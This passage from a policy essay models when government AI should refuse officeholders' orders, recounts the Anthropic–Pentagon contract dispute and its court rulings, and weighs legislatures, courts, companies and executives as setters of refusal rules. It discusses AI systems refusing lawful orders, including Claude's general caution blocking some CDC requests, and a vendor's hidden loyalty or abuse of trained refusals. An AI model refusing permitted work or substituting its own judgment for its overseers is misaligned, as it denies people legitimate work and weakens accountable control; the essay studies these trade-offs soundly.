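The size of any backlash should also depend on *f*. Voters would have little reason to resent a rule that wrongly blocks one order every twenty terms, but a system that blocks two reforms every term could easily become an election issue. A candidate might then promise to remove it, along with the limits that people still want. But the system can also deter abuse, because a would-be autocrat who expects it to refuse may never try to seize power.

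Some defenders of precaution accept that weighing every risk would be ideal, but doubt that officials can do it. Officials may be too optimistic or give in during a crisis, so a strict rule fixed in advance could protect them from their mistakes. Vermeule replies that the people who write strict rules have biases too. Countries often write constitutions just after a shocking abuse, when the public wants every possible safeguard against a repeat and gives little thought to their downsides. Lawmakers who wrote an obedience rule the month after a failed coup might also overlook the downsides of the safeguards they chose.

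His approach allows strict limits. He expects some particular precautions to pass a fair weighing of the risks, and the short list passes in the example because its *f* is small. It would fail if legislators kept adding acts to it after each scandal.

### "Tyrannophobia"

In *Tyrannophobia*, Posner and Vermeule (2009) argued that Americans' fear of dictatorship is irrational and has blocked reforms the country needed. The United States has never had a dictator or, in their view, come close to having one, and they thought it implausible that the fear had prevented dictatorship.

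They had other explanations for the good record. According to a Law & Liberty review of their book *The Executive Unbound*, they believe that politics and public opinion restrain presidents more than law does, and that a wealthy, educated public would not accept unlimited power. Vermeule (2011) also relied on a finding by Adam Przeworski and colleagues that no democracy had become authoritarian once its average income passed about $6,000 in 1995 dollars, a level far below that of the United States. In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) likewise estimated from historical data that the risk of a democratic breakdown in the United States was extremely low.

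In the example, the argument in "Tyrannophobia" implies a much smaller *p*. At *A* = 50, full obedience beats the short list only if *p* is below about 0.5 percent, or one would-be autocrat in 200 terms. If *p* were 0.1 percent, autocracy would have to be about 250 times as bad as a blocked reform for the short list to be worthwhile. So someone who accepts the argument could reasonably prefer an obedient system.

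The historical record cannot establish a *p* that low. The United States completed 59 four-year presidential terms between 1789 and 2025. If each term had carried a 1 percent chance of dictatorship, the country would still have had a 55 percent chance of avoiding one throughout. The absence of a dictatorship also shows only that no attempt succeeded, while *p* includes failed attempts. Chin and Wright count the effort to overturn the 2020 election as a failed attempt.

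The income threshold has also become less reliable. Hungary was well above it when Nord and colleagues began to classify it as an electoral autocracy in 2018. Wealth may still protect democracies, but it no longer appears to guarantee their survival.

In *The Value of "Tyrannophobia"* (2022), Tom Ginsburg, who studies constitutions, challenged the claim that the fear does no good, arguing that worry about tyranny helps keep democratic competition alive. If he is right, a country that stopped worrying could not expect its risk to stay as low. He also thought the main danger was erosion short of collapse, which he found easy to imagine in the United States. Erosion is less harmful than dictatorship but more common. If *A* were only 10 and *p* stayed at 5 percent, the short list would still produce a small gain, while law-following AI would do worse than full obedience.

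His argument is even stronger for a state AI. A fully obedient system would remove much of the human resistance that every American president has faced, so even if attempts have been rare, they may not stay rare. If a chooser estimates *p* from history and then picks full obedience, that choice could make the estimate wrong.

A reviewer in The Austrian raised a broader doubt about *The Executive Unbound*, suggesting that uncertainty about how badly a president might act could itself be a reason for caution. But uncertainty alone doesn't support having the AI refuse, because whoever chooses the rules is also unsure how many good policies it would block.

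### Which estimate decides the result

Changing one estimate at a time shows how much the example depends on each. *A* stays at 50 throughout, and full obedience always scores zero.

| Change | Short refusal list | Law-following AI | Open moral judgment | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.45 | 0.28 | −1.03 | Short list |
| *p* falls to 1 percent | 0.05 | −0.35 | −1.81 | Short list |
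| *p* rises to 7 percent | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.64 | Short list |
| *s* halves for every rule | 0.20 | −0.10 | −1.46 | Short list |
| *s* doubles for every rule | 0.95 | 1.03 | −0.15 | Law-following AI |
| *f* halves for every rule | 0.48 | 0.51 | −0.08 | Law-following AI |
| *f* doubles for every rule | 0.41 | −0.20 | −2.93 | Short list |

Rough estimates of *p* from political science range from 1 to 7 percent, depending on what counts as an attempt or a decline. The short list ranks first across that whole range, and law-following AI overtakes it only when *p* exceeds about 8.3 percent. So although *p* is the best-supported estimate, it helps little in choosing among the rules, unless the true rate is so low that full obedience ranks first.

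The short list would still do better than full obedience if its numbers were much worse. Its *s* could fall from 0.2 to about 0.02, or its *f* could rise tenfold, before full obedience did better. An AI system's refusals could therefore be much less effective than the example assumes and still be worth having, as long as the system almost never blocks a lawful order.

The short list's lead over law-following AI is far less secure. Law-following AI would do better than the short list if it wrongly blocked one order every four terms instead of one every two, or if it cut an autocrat's chance of success by 38 percentage points instead of 30. Both changes are small given how uncertain these figures are. If law-following AI blocked only one lawful order in ten terms, it would beat the short list comfortably, but if it blocked two per term, it would do worse than full obedience.

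Delaying doubtful orders instead of refusing them could also change the result. Suppose the law-following system held these orders for ten days, each mistaken delay did a fifth as much harm as a blocked reform, and *s* fell from 0.3 to 0.25 because some autocrats would wait out the delay. The system's net gain would then be 0.53, more than the short list's 0.45.

The choice between these rules depends on two estimates, and *f* is the easier one to improve. Governments give lawful orders every day, so an agency could learn fairly quickly how many of them a system would refuse, though someone would have to judge which orders were lawful before counting any refusal as wrongful. Coup attempts are rare and vary, so it may take decades to learn how much an AI system's refusal helps.

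## Who decides that an order is illegitimate

For a state AI to refuse illegitimate orders, someone must first decide which orders are illegitimate. The rule-setter, meaning whoever writes, interprets or can change the obedience rule, may be a company, an agency, a legislature or a court.

The most serious objection to any system that refuses orders is that software has no authority of its own. When it refuses an elected leader, it enforces the judgment of whoever set its rules. Voters may never have chosen those people and may have no way to remove them, yet their judgment applies in every office at once.

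Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected to a vendor supplying a system the military depends on while keeping control over lawful uses of it, because he thought this gave a private company a veto over lawful operations. He was writing for the America First Policy Institute about a court victory for Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. He accepted that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business.

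In *Who Checks the President?*, Rasmussen and Kwan (2026) take a similar view of soldiers. They think elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public, not the military, should check contentious policies.

The objection is that voters did not choose the people who decide which orders a system refuses. Full obedience has a rule-setter too, the officeholder, but pointing this out doesn't help much because voters did choose the officeholder. A better reply is that they also chose the legislature. If Congress has made it a crime to jail legislators without charge, a system that refuses to do so enforces a decision by elected people. The objection then applies only where the rule-setter goes beyond the law or takes a side in a real dispute about it, as it must when the order is to dismiss officials whom a statute protects. It also has little force against refusing to stop the certification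 of an election, because obeying that order would override the voters.

A refusal is also not a full veto as long as the officeholder can give the job to human staff or another vendor. The objection therefore becomes stronger as governments lose those staff or come to depend on a single supplier.

### Applying the veil to the rule-setter

People tend to judge a rule-setter by whoever holds the job now. Someone who likes a company's current leaders may be happy to let them decide what the army's AI refuses to do. But the chooser behind the veil does not know who will run the company in ten years, any more than they know who will be president.

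Suppose the new owner of a company that supplies the government's AI admires a would-be autocrat who has just lost an election. The winner orders a lawful investigation into whether the loser's staff destroyed public records. The company then releases a model that refuses to help and labels the investigation political persecution. A company that can block an illegitimate investigation can also block this lawful one and give a reason that sounds just as principled.

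The chooser may know general facts about each kind of rule-setter, such as how its members get and lose their jobs, how quickly they can change the rule and whether outsiders can read it. The chooser does not know who runs the company, which party controls the legislature or which president appointed the judges. In practice, it is hard to hide who appointed a judge because many news outlets print the president's name after the judge's, as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) did.

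### Two limits in a contract

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the clearest real fight over who sets the limits. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described its undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's contract terms for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban and could not see what military users asked the model to do. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

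That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI had enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, Anthropic argued that if such surveillance was legal, it was only because the law "has not yet caught up".

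By then Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. He met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and called their concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the company is both essential and a danger to national security.

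Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also said that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he made the designation formal under two procurement laws.

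Civilian agencies complied quickly. The General Services Administration announced on the first evening that it was suspending Claude on its shared AI service. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Lin later held that these measures began with unlawful retaliation. Human officials can evidently carry out an unlawful order within days when the president has given it in public and it only requires blocking some software.

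Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who wrote the memo behind the designation, feared that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

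Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop anything, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. On the morning after the designation, Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract wording and wrote that they were "very close". But Michael's concern about phone calls is reasonable even if he exaggerated the rest, because a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a vendor to decide whether its terms allow the next step.

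Claude had also refused some government work for reasons unrelated to the two limits. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. This is a small, documented example of a company's general caution hindering a public agency, probably unintentionally.

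### Two courts and two statutes

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Lin found that Anthropic could not change a model or switch it off after delivery, contrary to the government's initial argument that the company had a back door into deployed systems. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

The remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, which violated the Fifth. She also held that the designation did not fit the statute, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. But she agreed that the Pentagon could buy its AI from any company it liked.

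A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress had given the court sole power to review designations under that act. It upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

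The 2018 law has a broader definition of a supply-chain risk. It covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held this was manipulation because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," though the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions.

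Anthropic had replied that it had no remote switch. The majority answered that the military would need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic would shape each one through training. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term he considered essential, not because it supported regulating AI.

Henderson thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate". It appears in the statute beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggested to her that Congress meant deliberate subversion. She thought the law was not aimed at a company that states its restrictions openly. She also pointed out that, under the ruling, the vendor that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

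The two rulings on the statutes are compatible because only one of the two definitions requires an adversary. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The rulings concern the same few days, but their accounts of Hegseth's motives are much harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that he wanted to make an example of a critic, while the majority saw a buyer who had lost confidence in a supplier over a contract term.

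Neither ruling is likely to be final. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor." Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance. By 20 November the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects that it will, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

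### What the courts left open

Both courts were deciding whether the Pentagon could exclude a vendor and whether it had done so fairly. Neither ruled on whether mass surveillance of Americans by AI would be legal, or on whether government AI should ever refuse an order. Winning every remaining appeal would protect Anthropic from these penalties, but whichever side won, the Pentagon could still buy from other vendors and companies could still decline to sell to it.

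The D.C. Circuit's reasoning nevertheless matters for obedience rules, because it covers more than the two contract terms. The Institute for Law & AI had distinguished between two demands the government might make, that Anthropic supply the same model without the contractual limits or that it retrain the model to remove refusals. The majority treated trained refusals as a form of manipulation, so a company that trained a military model to refuse even a short, published list of acts could fall under the same definition. Few vendors will take that risk voluntarily. The reasoning would be harder to apply if Congress had ordered the refusals, because the vendor would then be obeying the law.

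The majority's best argument about the wider question is that someone has to be accountable for the result. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes its view that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance "the competing risks". Voters can punish them for rejecting a safe system or buying a dangerous one, but can't punish a vendor's board. Judges also know less about military operations than the officials in charge. In April, when the same court refused to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

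People who fear an obedient AI workforce point out that the executive's own lawyers usually decide what counts as lawful. If every vendor must allow whatever those lawyers approve, and AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might have refused, nobody is left who could object. Amodei made part of this case in a January essay, where he called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Rozenshtein, who had warned about this kind of executive in his lecture, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. So did 149 former judges and a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

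The two arguments are compatible. The fear of an obedient workforce is a reason to have limits, and the majority's point about responsibility is a reason not to let a company write them. Thayer's complaint about a private veto would also be much weaker if a statute set the same two limits.

### Four possible rule-setters

| Rule-setter | Who can remove or overrule it | Main advantage | Main danger |
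|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Its owners and board, or a government that changes vendor | It knows its model's weaknesses and can act before any law exists | It can change the rule in the next version, and voters have no say |
| Executive | Voters at the next election, and courts when someone sues | It is elected and knows what its agencies need | It is setting limits on itself |
| Legislature | Voters, and courts that strike down its laws | It is elected, includes the opposition and debates in public | It is slow, and the officeholder's party may control it |
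| Court | Higher courts, or a legislature that changes the law | It hears both sides and gives reasons | It has to wait for a lawsuit and often defers on national security |

Companies have the best information about what a system does badly. Anthropic's claim that Claude was unfit for lethal autonomous warfare was a technical judgment that few legislators could make. But a company can prevent very little by itself. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal did make the disagreement public, so courts and voters learned which uses the Pentagon wanted to keep open.

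If a company became the only possible supplier, the limits it placed on its AI would constrain the government much more. That would increase both the protection against an autocrat and the danger from the company, which is one reason for governments to keep several suppliers even when one has the best model.

**The executive** sets its own limits under an "all lawful uses" contract. Any strict rules it adopts can help prevent everyday mistakes, such as agencies using a system before testing it, but they are a poor defence against a would-be autocrat, who can delete them.

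**Courts** don't depend on the officeholder's approval, so they are better judges of whether the officeholder has broken the law. But Lin's ruling came almost six months after the designation, and the D.C. Circuit's almost seven. The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation, so it stayed in effect under the 2018 law throughout. Anthropic survived the wait, but a ruling after seven months would be little use to a lawmaker whom soldiers had locked out of a vote.

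Judicial deference makes the delay worse. In *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, Tuli (2026) uses the Anthropic case to argue that judges should distinguish real national security judgments from pretexts. That distinction is right, but the two courts show how hard it is to draw. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). A judge who trusts the secretary would see that as a reason to let him decide. Lin noted that the same worry applied to every company's model, so it could not explain why the secretary had singled out Anthropic's.

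Legislatures have the best claim to write the list of acts a system refuses. Their members are elected, and the losing party usually still holds seats. They can also bind every vendor at once, so an officeholder cannot escape a limit by switching suppliers. The Cato Institute has suggested considering legal limits on how federal law enforcement uses technology, to protect people from uses "that would not be possible in an analog era." Congress could turn a contract's ban on mass surveillance into law.

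But legislators often act late, which was Anthropic's reason for wanting limits beyond the law. A majority loyal to the officeholder may also repeal the list or never pass one. A company's narrow, published limits can be a reasonable stopgap until a legislature acts, as long as the government can refuse them and buy from someone else. They become harder to defend once a legislature has considered the same use and decided to permit it.

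The four can also share the work. A legislature could write the refusal list, and courts could settle disputes about its meaning. The company would train the system to follow the list and publish how it did so, and the executive could give any order the list allows. Nobody could both change the rule and decide how it applies, so a would-be autocrat, or a company that wanted power for itself, would need help from at least one of the others.

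### The rule-setter in the numbers

The earlier comparison of the rules counted the harm an officeholder might do and the harm of wrongful refusals. It assumed that rule-setters never misuse their position. To drop that assumption, let *q* be the extra chance per term that a rule makes it possible for its rule-setter to abuse power, and *C* the cost of that abuse. The net gain over full obedience becomes:

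Net gain = *p* × *s* × *A* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R* − *q* × *C*

A company could hide a secret loyalty even in a fully obedient system. That part of the danger is the same under every rule, so only the extra chance that a rule adds matters when comparing them.

Open moral judgment gives its rule-setter the most room for abuse, because outsiders have no fixed text against which to check a refusal. If it adds a 0.02 chance of abuse per term, and that abuse would be as bad as autocracy, at 50 units of harm, then the rule adds one unit of expected harm per term, whichever kind of leader is in office. Nobody has measured the probability or the harm.

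| Rule | Expected loss under a would-be autocrat | Expected loss under a legitimate leader | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full obedience | 40 | 0 | 16.5 |
| Short refusal list | 30 | 0.05 | 6.5 |
| Law-following AI | 25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Open moral judgment | 23.5 | 3 | 3 |

Minimax regret previously favoured open moral judgment but now favours law-following AI, whose largest regret is 1.5 units, compared with 3 for open judgment. The two rules tie when *q* is 0.5 percent, so a chance well below 2 percent is enough to cause this change. Maximin still favours open judgment until *q* passes 5 percent. Open judgment already had the lowest expected value of the four rules, and its expected net gain falls from −1.03 to −2.03.

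The table makes the other two refusing rules look better than they are, because somebody has to interpret the law for a law-following system and somebody has to maintain the short list. With *C* at 50, law-following AI loses its advantage over full obedience if its rule-setter adds about a 0.55 percent chance of abuse per term. For the short list, the threshold is about 0.9 percent. The short list is harder for a rule-setter to abuse, because anyone can read it and notice a refusal that isn't on it, but the margin is still small.

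Dividing the role between two bodies can keep *q* within that margin. Suppose each body has a 2 percent chance per term of trying to abuse the rule and needs the other's help to succeed. If the two act independently, the chance that both try in the same term is 0.04 percent, well within the margin for either rule. If one party controls both, the second might help half the time, which would raise the chance to 1 percent. At that level, even the short list does slightly worse than full obedience.

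## Getting real lawmakers to choose as if they did not know who will govern

Dividing the rule-setter's job between two bodies does little good if one party controls both, and lawmakers always know which party controls each. A senator voting on a list of orders that government AI must refuse knows who is president and can guess which of this year's orders the list would block. But Congress can write the list so that she can't easily tell which party it will help.

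### How much the president's name matters

The law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein surveyed Americans about a president who used a loophole to appoint officials despite the Senate's opposition. The Dish's *On Flip-Flopping* (2015) quotes Posner's account of the results. When the question named George W. Bush, most Republicans approved and most Democrats disapproved. When it named Barack Obama to a different group, the vast majority of Republicans objected and most Democrats approved.

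Posner and Sunstein, in *Institutional Flip-Flops*, attribute these reversals to "merits bias", in which wanting a particular result makes a hard question about who should hold power look easy. They also allow for more innocent causes. For example, living under a powerful president may teach people to want limits. The constitutional scholar Tushnet (2016) objected that only an individual can flip-flop, whereas most of their examples concern groups such as "Republican Senators". His objection applies less to the survey, because only the president's name changed.

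The political scientists Gabor Simonovits, Jennifer McCoy and Levente Littvay tested the same double standard with invented scenarios. In *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat* (2022), Americans gave more support to policies that erode democratic norms when their own party was in power. The effect was largest among strong partisans and people who felt threatened by the other party. An earlier version, *Democratic Hypocrisy* (2020), found the double standard in both parties, although Republicans supported such policies more than Democrats did, whichever party governed.

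*It's Not Just Trump* (Littvay, McCoy and Simonovits, 2024) examined attitudes under real presidents, using surveys from 2006 to 2021 that asked whether a president could ever be justified in shutting down Congress. About 27 percent of people who shared the president's party said yes, compared with about 11 percent of those whose party was out of power. The gap was 10 points under unified government and more than 26 under divided government. So the president's supporters were most willing to let him close Congress when the other party had some control over it.

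Littvay and colleagues also ran their own online surveys in August 2020 and December 2021, asking about 16 breaches of democratic norms, such as banning protests or ignoring court rulings. After Joe Biden replaced Trump, average support for the breaches fell by 13.6 points among Republicans and rose by 10.6 among Democrats. The one exception was that Republicans became even more willing to accept candidates who reject election results. Most respondents still opposed every item except governing by executive order, which is encouraging for a refusal list that names only extreme acts.

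Fewer Americans support democratic norms consistently from one president to the next. Drutman's *Why You Might Be a Democracy Hypocrite* combined several rounds of surveys and found that only about 27 percent supported them every time. The figure was 45 percent for Democrats, 13 percent for Republicans and 18 percent for independents.

Politicians draft statutes, so their attitudes matter more here than voters' do. Bram (2025), in *Elitism versus Populism*, ran experiments on both groups. In one, 308 state legislators considered a plan to let a governor appoint the whole committee that draws voting districts. Some read that their own party controlled the state. The control group read only about "legislators", so they could not tell which party would gain. In a parallel experiment, 486 local officials judged similar plans for local government.

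Bram found that politicians, much like the public, gave these plans more support when their own side would benefit. Yet local officials gave overwhelmingly principled answers when he asked them abstract questions about minority rights. A legislator's general praise for limits on government AI is therefore weak evidence of how she will vote. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the state legislators had chosen to answer an email, so the results may not describe legislators in general.

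Politicians seldom admit to this reasoning, but Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, came close. She had long wanted to end the filibuster, which lets a Senate minority block most bills. After Republicans won the presidency and both chambers in 2024, she said she was no longer pushing to end it, but would have been if Democrats had won all three.

### Vermeule's veil rules

In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, Vermeule (2001) asked how a constitution could make self-interested officials choose more impartially. One way is to keep them from knowing who they are, as Rawls's thought experiment does. The other is to let them know who they are but make it uncertain who will gain from a decision. For instance, an official who regulates the stock market can put her investments in a blind trust so that she cannot tell which decisions would make her richer. Real constitutions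 mostly use this second method, which Vermeule finds in four devices.

**General wording.** The American Constitution bars Congress from passing laws that punish named people. Lawmakers who have to write a law for everyone run some risk that it will be used against them or their friends. An obedience rule can offer the same protection by covering "any officeholder" and describing acts, such as jailing a legislator without charge.

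**Prospective effect.** Even when a law is worded generally, lawmakers can tell whom it will affect if it applies to past acts. Vermeule imagines a statute that imposes death on everyone who has already stolen. Legislators who have never stolen can vote for it without fear. A refusal list that Congress drafts to undo a president's recent orders has a similar defect, however general its wording.

Congress should therefore settle how government AI treats a disputed election before one arises. Senator John Sherman made this point in 1886 about a bill on counting presidential votes. It had come up at the start of an administration, he said, "when no party advantage can be derived from our decision". Flanders (2012), in *Election Law Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, adds a legal reason to act early, arguing that courts may owe extra deference to election rules made when neither party could know which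 of them would benefit. One of his examples is Alaska's rule that voters must spell a write-in candidate's name correctly.

**Long duration.** If a rule will last for decades, lawmakers can't predict whom it will help. Vermeule doubts that this restrains them much, because politicians care far more about the next two years than the next twenty. They can also write a rule so narrowly that it never applies again. In *Bush v. Gore*, the case that settled the 2000 election, the Supreme Court limited its reasoning to "the present circumstances".

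Another weakness of long-lasting rules is that later officials can reinterpret them. Republicans who expect Democrats to explain away any precedent may think restraint would bind only their own side. A refusal list has the same weakness. If it bars a state AI from helping to defy a "final" court order, a later administration can argue that almost no order is final. Congress can reduce this risk by defining such words in the statute.

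If a law takes effect only after a delay, lawmakers can't judge it by the near future, which they can predict, and must choose without knowing how they will fare under it. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment, for example, delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election, so a member who might lose her seat could be voting a pay rise for the rival who replaces her.

Vermeule also mentions random selection, which American constitutional law hardly uses. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using it to choose a panel of judges for disputes about government AI.

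All these devices may lead to worse rules, because lawmakers know less about the rules' effects. Vermeule warns that delaying every law for ten years would leave a country governed by laws that ill-informed legislators wrote a decade earlier. The danger is greater for AI, since a technical standard can be out of date within a year or two. Lists of forbidden acts go out of date more slowly, because an act such as jailing legislators without charge will mean much the same in 2035. Congress could list the forbidden acts in the statute and leave the technical tests to later regulations.

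Veil rules also weaken motivation, because politicians work hardest for measures that benefit them. Few may push for a rule that hides who will benefit from it. Vermeule uses this to explain why the Constitution places more veil rules on Congress than on the president. The framers feared overactive legislatures and wanted an energetic executive, even if some of that energy served the president's own interests.

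That arrangement works badly for an obedience rule. The executive can change an AI system's settings quickly, knowing exactly whom the change will help, while Congress has to pass a law whose benefits to its members are uncertain. Vermeule acknowledges that people who worry about modern presidential power might want the opposite arrangement. He sees the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes federal agencies treat similar cases the same way, as a partial step in that direction.

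### A statute that waits for the next president

Suppose Congress passed a short refusal list in spring 2027, to take effect when the next presidential term begins on 20 January 2029. A simple model shows why the president's party might accept this list but reject one that applied immediately.

Let *G* be what a party gains from the list during a term when its opponents hold the presidency, and *L* what the list costs the party during a term when it governs. The party has a chance *w* of winning the next presidential election, and it gives the next term a weight *d* compared with what remains of this one. For simplicity, the model treats the rest of this term as a full one and ignores everything after the next. The delayed list is then worth this much to the party:

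*d* × [(1 − *w*) × *G* − *w* × *L*]

An immediate list has the same value plus its effect now, a loss of *L* for the governing party and a gain of *G* for the opposition. The table uses the invented values *G* = 3, *L* = 1, and *w* = *d* = 0.5.

| Party | List applies immediately | List applies after the next election |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the presidency now | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| In opposition now | 3.5 | 0.5 |

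The governing party opposes the immediate list and supports the delayed one. The opposition likes both but gives up most of its expected gain under the delayed list, because that list does not affect the current president.

Delay also partly addresses Vermeule's worry about short-sighted politicians. A smaller *d* makes the delayed list less valuable to both parties without turning a gain into a loss. But if *d* fell to 0.1, the list would be worth only 0.1 to each party, and few legislators would spend much effort on it.

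The timing of the vote also matters. In spring 2027, neither party can be sure of winning in November 2028. A month before the election, one side may be well ahead in the polls and see the list as a burden on its own president. After the election, lawmakers know who will govern, and the outgoing Congress could even repeal the list before it took effect if the president signed the repeal or enough members voted to override his veto.

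A president in his final term might sign the delayed list because he knows it won't bind him. But that makes the delay hard to defend if he is the person people fear. Congress would then also have to withhold some systems until he left office.

### Parties that expect to lose

The governing party in this example accepts a limit on its own future presidents because it may soon be in opposition. Political scientists call this reasoning political insurance.

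Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) is an early account of how groups design government agencies when they expect to lose power. A group in power knows that it will lose power eventually, so it surrounds the agencies it creates with detailed rules that successors will find hard to undo. The agencies may work badly because their creators cared more about protecting them from opponents than about letting them do their jobs.

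Rui de Figueiredo narrowed the prediction in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (2002). In his model, electorally weak groups have the strongest reason to restrict what their successors can do, since a rare spell in office may be their only chance to set policy. Groups that expect to take turns in power can do better by leaving each other free to govern.

Tom Ginsburg applied the insurance idea to courts in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). Parties that don't know who will win the first elections want a strong court to protect them if they lose. When South Korea's parties negotiated a new constitution in 1987, none of the main contenders could count on winning the presidency. The parties created the Constitutional Court that removed Yoon in 2025. In Taiwan, where one party expected to stay dominant, the court gained power more slowly.

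In the model of the delayed list, the governing party supports the list if its chance of winning, *w*, is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). The opposition's chance of winning is 1 − *w*, so it supports the list if *w* is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). Insurance should therefore produce agreement when *w* is between these two values. If *G* is three times *L*, that range is 25 to 75 percent. If *G* is only 1.2 times *L*, it shrinks to about 45 to 55 percent.

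This favours a short list. A lawful government loses almost nothing if its AI refuses to help jail legislators, so *L* is small and the parties can agree even when the election isn't close. A broader rule that might block either party's programme has a larger *L*. Moe's account also suggests that a party that expects to lose may try to protect its policies along with the constitution, for example by forbidding government AI to cancel its favourite grants. The next administration would then have good reason to repeal the whole list.

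Bram's results complicate the theory, because politicians in highly competitive districts were among the most willing to entrench their party's power, even though they have an obvious reason to fear losing. Perhaps a legislator in a close race values an immediate advantage more than protection after a defeat. If so, a close presidential race might help the parties agree on a list, while close races for Congress might make agreement harder.

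Bram also found that respondents overestimated their opponents' support for antidemocratic policies. Fear of the other party makes insurance more attractive, but it also makes people doubt that their opponents will keep the bargain. It might therefore help if negotiators showed each side what the other said in private surveys.

### Asking people to imagine the veil

Lawmakers could also try to reason as if they did not know who would govern. Experiments suggest that doing so changes people's choices, although nobody has tried it on the question of how obedient government AI should be.

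In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, researchers at Google DeepMind, described five studies they ran with colleagues. The 2,508 participants, recruited online in the United Kingdom, chose a principle for an AI system to follow. Participants who did not know whether their own position was advantaged or disadvantaged were more likely than those who knew to choose a principle that put the worst-off first over one that maximised the total benefit.

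The team's paper, *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*, also tested whether participants kept their choices after learning their positions. Those who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to do so, even when they had a selfish reason to change. This is useful evidence for a legislature, whose members will later learn who won the election.

Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman used a different exercise in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019). In seven experiments with 6,261 participants, some people first considered what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be, then answered an ordinary version of the same dilemma. They chose the option that did the most good overall more often than the other participants, whether they were deciding a medical case, donating real money or setting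 policy for self-driving cars.

One set of experiments therefore made people favour the worst-off, and the other the greatest total benefit. The tasks were different, so the results don't contradict each other. They suggest that imagining a veil of ignorance reduces bias but doesn't settle the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi.

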